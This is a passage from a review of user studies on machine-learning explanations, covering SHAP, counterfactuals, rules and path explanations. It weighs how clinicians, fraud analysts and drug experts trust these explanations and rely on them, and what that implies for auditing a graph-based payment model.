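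*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss et al., 2026) compared feature scores with other kinds of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians. The explanations were for a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five patients, participants saw feature scores from Integrated Gradients, a counterfactual, and a rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. They rated their agreement that each explanation had increased their trust, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

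The average was 0.54 for feature scores, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. In a questionnaire after all the cases, the order was the same, but the differences in trust were no longer statistically significant. Participants also listed the five features they considered most important for each patient and could revise the list after each explanation. They made an average of 0.81 changes after seeing feature scores, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals.

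However, some of the feature scores' extra influence may have come from showing more features. Their charts showed the five highest-scoring features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. They averaged 5.6 features, against 3.8 for each of the other two explanations.

All five patients were also at high risk, and the researchers had adjusted the data to raise that risk further. The clinicians never had to recognise a false alarm, so the study measured stated trust and influence but could not measure appropriate reliance. It also used Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP, though the scores look much the same on a chart. The result is therefore better evidence about how clinicians respond to ranked features than about Shapley values.

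For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals. They showed them one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure, based on seven clinical measurements and explained with SHAP, counterfactuals and rules. Most of the professionals preferred SHAP because its chart was intuitive. They valued counterfactuals for pointing towards action but had reservations about using them to choose a treatment, and they found the rules too superficial. SHAP was also the favourite of the ten clinicians who compared it with a decision tree and a Bayesian network in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*. These are stated preferences, and the interviews covered only a single case.

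Haas and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which radiologists diagnosed more accurately with a model that showed heatmaps than with one that gave no explanation. But those who saw the heatmaps overruled the model's wrong outputs less often, and an auditor would care most about that safeguard.

### Content and format

If clinicians like SHAP for its chart, they might like any method that came with the same chart. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the two influences. They explained the predictions of QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk, with SHAP and with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. The Occlusion-1 score of a feature is the change in predicted risk when that feature alone goes back to its baseline value:

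$$e_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline})$$

One invented patient had a predicted risk of 31.9 percent. Occlusion-1 assigned scores of 30.8 to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to indigestion. These three scores alone add up to 81.6, far more than the predicted risk, because the features interact. SHAP avoids this double counting by dividing each interaction among the features.

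The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP as a chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as text, in phrases such as "age of 65 increased this risk". They rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, both from 0 to 10. The table gives the estimated advantage of Occlusion-1 over the SHAP chart, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant:

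| Format of Occlusion-1 | Public: understanding | Public: trust | Students: understanding | Students: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.57* |
| Text | 0.80* | 0.46* | 0.67* | 0.23 |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. The public's ratings of their own understanding support this, since Occlusion-1 had a clear advantage as text but almost none as a chart. The evidence on trust is weaker. Among the public, the chart and the text had nearly the same advantage, although only one advantage was statistically significant. Among students, the chart did better. When the two formats were compared directly, trust did not differ significantly in either group.

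The experiment also had no text version of SHAP, because the researchers could not find wording that was both simple and accurate. It therefore can't show whether SHAP would gain from text too.

A separate question tested what participants had understood. They chose among four descriptions of what the percentages meant, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. For SHAP, the estimated success rate was about 32 percent among the public and 24 percent among students, neither reliably better than guessing. Yet the public rated their understanding of the SHAP chart at 5.6 out of 10, and the students rated theirs at 6.2. Only the students judging Occlusion-1 did reliably better than chance, at about 39 percent. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have been too hard, but an auditor should not assume that someone given a SHAP chart knows what the numbers mean.

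Making a SHAP chart easier to read can remove information. According to the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, health professionals like simple bar charts and whole-number percentages, and they find decimals, negative values and totals other than 100 confusing. Leaving SHAP's negative scores out of a chart that explains why an account was frozen would make the chart easier to read, but it would also hide the evidence in the customer's favour.

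### Fraud analysts and alert reviewers

People who check a model's alerts have a job much closer to an auditor's. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked participants to decide whether a model's positive predictions were correct. Some of the alerts were false, so this task comes close to measuring appropriate reliance. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year really did. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well.

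The study included 159 people. In the first experiment, the students were right 59 percent of the time before they saw SHAP explanations and 61 percent afterwards. The difference was not significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. A second experiment, in which participants saw some alerts with SHAP explanations and others without, also found no significant benefit.

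The students' written reflections suggest why. They took an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence that the prediction was correct, and mentally adjusted the confidence score when it didn't match. This strategy works only if a model's mistakes tend to come with strange explanations. If a model is wrong for reasons that look sensible, a faithful explanation would encourage people to accept the error. The study was also limited because the model used only five features, the participants were not professionals, and those in the first experiment had already answered once before they saw SHAP explanations.

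Two studies tested explanations with the same three professional fraud analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts reviewed online payments that were hard for a deployed model to classify. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under different conditions. Half the payments in the first study were fraudulent, while the second kept the real rate of 15 percent, let analysts refer doubtful payments to a senior colleague, and added fake explanations made of randomly chosen features.

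Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy as the main measure with the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the shop. With the values they chose, it is

$$\text{Regret} = \frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}} + 3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the total value of legitimate payments that analysts rejected, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of fraudulent payments they approved, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ is the value of all legitimate payments. A missed fraud costs three times its value because the shop loses the goods, pays penalties and attracts more fraud. The 4 in the denominator is the sale itself (1) plus future business worth three times as much (3).

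The choice between accuracy and regret matters a great deal. An analyst who approved every payment would be 85 percent accurate, better than the analysts in the study were under any condition. But if all payments had the same value, that analyst's regret would be about 13 percent, worse than under any condition.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy (%) | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy (%) | 2022: regret (%) | 2022: seconds |
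|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7 | 9.0 | 56.3 |

In 2021, the score lowered accuracy and SHAP appeared to reverse most of that loss, although SHAP was not significantly better than the score alone. In 2022, the score raised accuracy, and SHAP only made the analysts slower. Some of the slowdown may reflect unfamiliarity, because the analysts saw SHAP first and the random features near the end, when they may have learned to ignore explanations. But no real explanation improved decisions over the score alone, and random features did about as well.

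Analysts most often said they were sure of their decision with LIME (36 percent of the time), followed by SHAP (27 percent) and the score (24 percent). LIME also had the highest regret, 11.6 percent, though that difference was not significant. Analysts were less confident with random features, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but this did not change how well they decided. Ratings and accuracy were similarly mismatched in the earlier study, where TreeInterpreter, another method that scores features, got the most favourable ratings but the lowest accuracy of the three explainers.

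Neither study measured acceptance of advice directly, because the model gave these payments a mid-range score rather than a recommendation. Both depend on the same three people. Even so, the studies are the most relevant evidence here for a payment company, since they used real transactions, a deployed model and professionals doing their normal work. In interviews after the second study, the analysts said that explanations helped them decide where to look, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions.

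### A written narrative for a graph neural network

A GNN explanation can be harder to read than a list of patient measurements, because it may include a piece of the graph as well as feature scores. Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, gave both to a language model, along with the data and the prediction, and asked it to write a short narrative. They then surveyed 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners about two GNNs. One predicted whether a basketball player had a high salary, using a network of Twitter connections, and the other predicted film ratings. Participants rated GNNExplainer's subgraph and feature scores, the narrative, and the two together, from 1 to 5:

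| Statement | Subgraph and scores | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| It is convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| It is suitable for communicating predictions | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Respondents rated the narrative alone as significantly more understandable and convincing than GNNExplainer's output, but it did not significantly increase their trust, whereas the combination did. The survey recorded only ratings, so it measured stated trust but not the other two kinds.

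The published examples give reason for caution. GNNExplainer's weights show how important an input is, but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction, so the language model has to supply the direction. For one player with a predicted high salary, the language model wrote that players in his position often earn more, which is general knowledge about basketball and not a finding about the GNN. It also presented his Twitter connections as support for the prediction, although the connection it singled out as heavily weighted was to a player with a low salary. A reader could find this narrative more convincing than the raw scores while learning less from it about the GNN. The narrative would also repeat any errors in GNNExplainer's ranking.

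Clinicians' preference for SHAP is weak evidence of how users would respond to it on graphs. A nurse can check a high score for heart rate against years of experience, but an analyst has no similar expectation about a score of 1/6 for the payment from H to A. The gap between what people say and how well they decide probably carries over to graphs, because it appeared among professional analysts and its explanation doesn't depend on the data being in a table.

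Auditors also have a different task from the participants in these SHAP experiments, none of whom were asked to find a fault in a model. On a graph, finding one could require information that SHAP's single scores leave out. A researcher could test this by showing users the chart that SHAP produces for both payment models and asking what T's score would be if the payment from H to A were an error and F's fraud report were withdrawn. Users could only guess, however much they trusted the chart, because the two models share the chart but give different answers.

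## Whether users trust path explanations

A path shows an analyst how the evidence reached the account, which a SHAP chart leaves out. Researchers have tested paths mainly on people who judge drug predictions or facts in a knowledge graph, not on fraud analysts. In these tests, participants judged predictions more accurately with paths than with scattered facts or no explanation. None of the tests checked whether participants could tell a path the model had used from one it had not.

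### Why designers chose paths

TxGNN's explainer displays paths between a disease and a drug, a format that came from a design study. In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues describe how they built DrugExplorer, a tool for biologists and physicians who must pick a few predicted drugs for expensive laboratory tests. They studied how these experts explain a drug's effect to each other. For example, ibuprofen relieves pain because it blocks the enzyme COX, which the body needs to make prostaglandins, and prostaglandins play an important part in pain. This explanation is already a chain from ibuprofen to COX, to a biological pathway, to pain.

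In a ranking of three explanation formats by how closely they resembled the experts' reasoning, paths came first. Subgraphs came second, because a subgraph may contain a sensible path but the user has to find it. Lists of important neighbours came last, because they show what the GNN collected around the drug and the disease but not how the two connect.

This ranking reflects how experts like to reason, and the model may work differently even when its explanation is displayed as paths. Wang and colleagues chose the algorithm separately from the display format. They picked GraphMask for its fidelity and converted its output into whichever format they wanted to show.

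GradPath, the method for explaining predictions in knowledge graphs, also began with interviews, though Di Mauro and colleagues spoke to only five people. Three had a background in machine learning and judged predicted family relations. The other two, engineers who knew the customers of a company's recommender system, judged predictions about those customers' preferences. The interviewees wanted connected facts, and they found two or three explanations helpful but more than ten confusing.

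DrugExplorer handles long lists of paths by grouping them into meta-paths. Its main table has a column for each drug and a row for each meta-path, and each cell gives the number of matching paths. Users can hide rows they find unconvincing, such as a meta-path that connects a drug to a disease because the drug's target protein and a disease protein are both absent from the same part of the body. Hiding that row makes sense for a biologist choosing drugs to test, but it would be a mistake in an audit, which is meant to find out whether the model relies on senseless patterns.

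### Drug predictions with and without paths

Wang and colleagues tested the formats on twelve medical professionals: five physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each saw 16 predictions that a drug could treat a disease, 12 of them right and 4 wrong. For each one, they judged whether the drug could treat the disease and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four predictions came with paths, four with a subgraph, four with important nodes, and four with only the model's confidence score. The order varied between participants.

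| What participants saw | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.542 | 2.38 | 18 |
| Score and important nodes | 0.542 | 2.69 | 93 |
| Score and subgraph | 0.667 | 3.17 | 92 |
| Score and paths | 0.792 | 3.54 | 58 |

Huang and colleagues present the results in the first and last rows as the human evaluation of TxGNN. The participants and figures match, so both rows seem to describe the same experiment. The article describes 192 trials, but that total seems to cover all four formats, which leaves 48 judgements for each. Participants were right in 38 of 48 judgements with paths and 26 of 48 with the score alone. The reported 46 percent improvement is relative; the absolute gain is 25 percentage points, or one more correct answer out of four for the average participant.

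Participants were significantly more accurate and more confident with paths than with the score alone or with the important nodes. Paths took less time than subgraphs, but accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the two. Participants spent three times as long on a prediction with paths as with only a score. Longer thought alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since they spent even longer with the important nodes and were no more accurate than without them.

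The statistical evidence for the gain in accuracy is weak (P = 0.044), and Huang and colleagues did not adjust for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction for the three measures would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The results for confidence (P = 0.004) and time (P = 0.001) would remain significant, but the gain in accuracy would not.

A bigger problem is the mix of right and wrong predictions. Someone who accepted all 16 would score 0.75, much better than the experts did with the score alone and only slightly worse than they did with paths. Paths may have helped participants spot the wrong predictions, or they may simply have made participants more willing to say yes. Suppose that each format had the same mix overall, with 36 judgements of right predictions and 12 of wrong ones. The published accuracy figures would then fit any of these invented cases:

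| Possible case | Right predictions accepted (of 36) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 12) | Correct judgements (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Paths, more acceptance | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Paths, better judgement | 26 | 12 | 38 |

Participants were more accurate with paths than without them, which may have been because they accepted more predictions or because they judged them better. Greater acceptance would worry an auditor, since it would mean participants caught fewer wrong predictions when they saw paths. An auditor would welcome better judgement, which would mean they caught every wrong prediction.

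Huang and colleagues report that paths made participants significantly more confident in correct predictions, which is compatible with both explanations. They also conclude that paths helped experts find where predictions fail. Supporting that conclusion requires separate results for incorrect predictions, but the article's accuracy figures combine correct and incorrect predictions. Even separate results would be weak evidence, because they would rest on about a dozen judgements per format.

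Stated trust also rose. In a questionnaire after the tasks, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations, though the article gives this as 75 percent, which would be nine people. Participants came through personal contacts and the mailing lists of related institutions, and they gave their ratings to the team that built the tool, so politeness may have raised the ratings.

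### How experts read the paths

All twelve participants told Wang and colleagues that they had relied first on their own medical knowledge. Nine said they still checked the explanation when their knowledge was enough to decide, both to confirm their decision and to judge the explanation. When they didn't know the drug or the disease, they looked at whether the path made medical sense. Five said that a path from the disease to a protein to a drug targeting that protein was strong evidence. One dismissed paths through shared anatomy as closer to correlation than causation.

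Wang and colleagues saw no blind trust in this behaviour, but the participants could still miss an error that came with a sensible explanation, as could the students who judged alerts with SHAP.

In the DrugExplorer design study, the model suggested pergolide and orphenadrine for Alzheimer's disease, and the tool displayed paths from the proteins these drugs act on to proteins associated with the disease. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some studies report the drugs to be unsuitable for these patients, but still count the suggestion in the model's favour because it picked up a real association. A physician needs to know whether a drug would help or harm, but these paths show only that it is connected to the disease, so they would look just as convincing in a warning against it.

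A similar ambiguity arose when Huang and colleagues compared three of TxGNN's predictions with medical evidence. For Kleefstra's syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, TxGNN ranked the sleeping pill zolpidem first. The displayed path ran through a gene for a receptor that zolpidem acts on. Although a sedative seems a poor choice for an already underactive brain, the researchers pointed to case reports in which zolpidem had temporarily activated dormant neurons. These reports make the drug a more interesting candidate for research, but they are not evidence that TxGNN ranked it first because of that path. They would be equally relevant if the model had used something else.

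Ten participants also tried the full tool and gave interviews. All found the explanations easy to understand, but three said differences between the display and real biology could be confusing. DrugExplorer draws a thicker line for an edge that matters more to the prediction, which users can easily mistake for a stronger biological relation. In a payment network, a thick line from H to A could likewise look like a large payment. Five interviewees wanted more detail about the nodes and edges. One explained that a path through a biological pathway could be strong evidence, but only if he knew how the protein took part in it. The model had only the types of the edges, so it could not have used such details.

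Explanations that listed important nodes led to a different kind of error because they didn't show the connection participants wanted between the drug and the disease. Two participants searched the lists for nodes the drug and the disease shared, which one called "extremely painful". Others treated the nodes as background and supplied the connection from their own knowledge. Wang and colleagues describe this as reshaping the explanation to fit how the experts already think. Someone reading SHAP scores for single accounts could do the same, and then credit the model with a money trail they had worked out themselves.

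Three participants also changed their opinions after using the explanations. During the tutorial, one of them thought subgraphs were far better than the other formats. After judging the 16 predictions, this participant said that paths gave all the necessary information more directly and that the subgraph was only more attractive. A survey that showed people explanations without giving them a task would have recorded only their first impressions.

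### Family relations and public facts

GradPath's evaluation is better designed to measure appropriate reliance because half of the predictions testers saw were wrong, so testers who accepted everything would score about 50 percent. Di Mauro and colleagues compared GradPath with Gradient Rollback, an older method that lists the most influential training facts whether or not they connect. Testers saw a prediction with an explanation from one of the two methods and judged whether the prediction was correct.

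In a test on family relations, 23 of the researchers' coworkers were right 83 percent of the time with GradPath and 35 percent of the time with the older Gradient Rollback. They marked an average of 1.64 facts per prediction as helpful with GradPath and 0.55 with Gradient Rollback, although GradPath showed at most three facts and Gradient Rollback showed five. In a second test, members of the public judged facts from CoDEx, a dataset drawn from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and were right 58.0 percent of the time with GradPath and 44.7 percent with Gradient Rollback. The differences in accuracy were statistically significant in both tests and in a smaller public test on family relations.

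People did worse with Gradient Rollback than they would have by accepting everything, probably because "not sure" counted as a wrong answer. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, testers mostly gave a verdict when they felt confident and otherwise said they were unsure. GradPath's advantage therefore comes partly from more people giving an answer, and perhaps also from better answers. The testers' tendency to answer only when confident also helps explain why stated confidence was almost equal for the two methods, at 1.77 and 1.71 out of 2 among the coworkers.

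A second analysis of the public's answers gave partial credit for cautious answers. Certainty that a prediction was right scored 1, certainty that it was wrong scored −1, "likely" answers scored 0.5 or −0.5, and "can't assess" scored 0. The error was the distance between this score and the truth, which was 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Answering "can't assess" every time would therefore give an average error of 1.

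| Dataset | Error with Gradient Rollback | Error with GradPath |
|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| CoDEx | 0.98 | 0.80 |

On CoDEx, the facts from Gradient Rollback barely helped the testers. GradPath helped, but the public's accuracy was still much closer to guessing than to perfect.

These figures exclude testers who seemed inattentive. Each public test began with 105 testers. Di Mauro and colleagues removed everyone who had accepted or rejected every prediction or had failed simple control questions, which left 26 people for family relations and 55 for CoDEx. This is a reasonable way to exclude people who click through a survey for the money, but it also excludes anyone who sincerely trusted every prediction, and a payment company may well employ such analysts.

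The tests had no condition without explanations, so they can't show how much GradPath helped overall. Each person judged 12 family relations after two practice ones, and each method explained about half. Everyone saw the same predictions in the same order, but the paper doesn't specify whether each prediction was also paired with the same method for everyone. If it was, the two methods explained different predictions, and a few easy ones for one method could have widened the gap between them.

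Even with these problems, the results are fairly strong evidence that connected facts help people check a prediction. In the kinship example, the facts about Pierre prove that Angela is Marco's sister. If the model had wrongly predicted that she was his aunt, the same facts would have shown the mistake. But a tester can work out the relationship from these facts alone, without learning anything about the model.

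### Why choosing the best explanation measures plausibility

PaGE-Link, which looks for short paths between two nodes that a model has linked, has the largest preference survey. Its developers explained each of 100 predicted links between authors and papers with PaGE-Link and with adapted versions of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two methods that select separate edges. They asked students, engineers, researchers and professors which explanation best showed why the model predicted that the author would like the paper. Respondents chose PaGE-Link in 78.79 percent of the 340 responses, compared with the third expected from random choices.

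PaGE-Link was easy to prefer in its user survey because both alternatives often returned scattered edges. The survey shows that people prefer connected explanations to scattered ones, as GradPath's interviewees did. It doesn't test whether they prefer PaGE-Link's paths to those another search would find, because no other method in the survey looked for paths.

The respondents could not judge whether an explanation was faithful. They were asked why the model made its prediction, but they saw only the predicted link and three pieces of the graph, and they could not change the graph and rerun the model. They had to choose the reason they found most convincing, so their answers measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

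They might vote the same way even if the model only added up the two nodes' degrees, because PaGE-Link would still display sensible-looking paths.

Most analysts might find F→H→A→T more convincing than F→H→B→T in the payment network, perhaps because they consider card payments riskier. That preference would match the path F's evidence took in Model 1 but not in Model 2.

Measuring decisions instead of preferences does not solve this problem, because the drug experts and GradPath's testers could use a path as a source of facts about medicine or families whether or not it had influenced the prediction. A useful control would be a path that connects the same two nodes but was chosen without using the model. If people did just as well with the control paths, the benefit would come from the graph and not from the explanation of the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a control of this kind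 when they showed random features to fraud analysts, but neither the drug experiment nor the tests of GradPath and PaGE-Link had an equivalent.

A path that reveals a known drug target or a suspicious payment helps a physician or fraud analyst make a decision even if the model did not use it, and that may be enough for them. But an auditor has to report on the model, so a path that the model ignored is misleading, even if it is true and relevant.

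### Paths compared with SHAP

No published study appears to have shown the same users both SHAP scores and path explanations of one graph classifier. The gains also cannot be compared across studies, because the tasks, models and share of wrong predictions differed. The drug experts' accuracy rose by 25 percentage points with paths, while the fraud analysts were no more accurate with SHAP than with the model's score alone.

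In the closest direct comparison of formats, ten clinicians preferred SHAP to a decision tree and a Bayesian network. Neither alternative showed a path through a graph, so the result is weak evidence of which format they would choose for a prediction that depended on links between accounts or proteins.

The drug experiment is closer in content because its important nodes, like SHAP scores for nodes, pointed to separate parts of the graph without showing a route between them. Participants did no better with these nodes than with the score alone, but did significantly better with paths. This suggests that node scores might be of little help in tasks where people reason about connections. But the nodes came from GraphMask and lacked the signed contributions that SHAP provides. The task also favoured paths, because the experts were looking for a mechanism. Someone checking whether a model uses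 gender would have less need for a mechanism.

The number of paths could also reduce their advantage, since a thousand walks can lead to one account even in a three-layer network. Any display short enough to read would leave out most of them, and a user might not realise how much the omitted paths contributed to the score. SHAP has the same problem with long lists of accounts, but the scores of the omitted accounts can be added into a single figure. Walk scores can be added in the same way, but the paths in these user studies had no scores that add up to the prediction.

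The two payment models would make a fair test. Researchers could ask users what T's score would be without H's payment to A and F's fraud report. One group could get SHAP scores, another the table of walk scores, and a third only the paths, without scores. Users with the table would only have to cross out every route that starts at F or passes through A and add up the rest. The third group would see the same four routes for both models, so they would have to guess, as would the group with SHAP scores.
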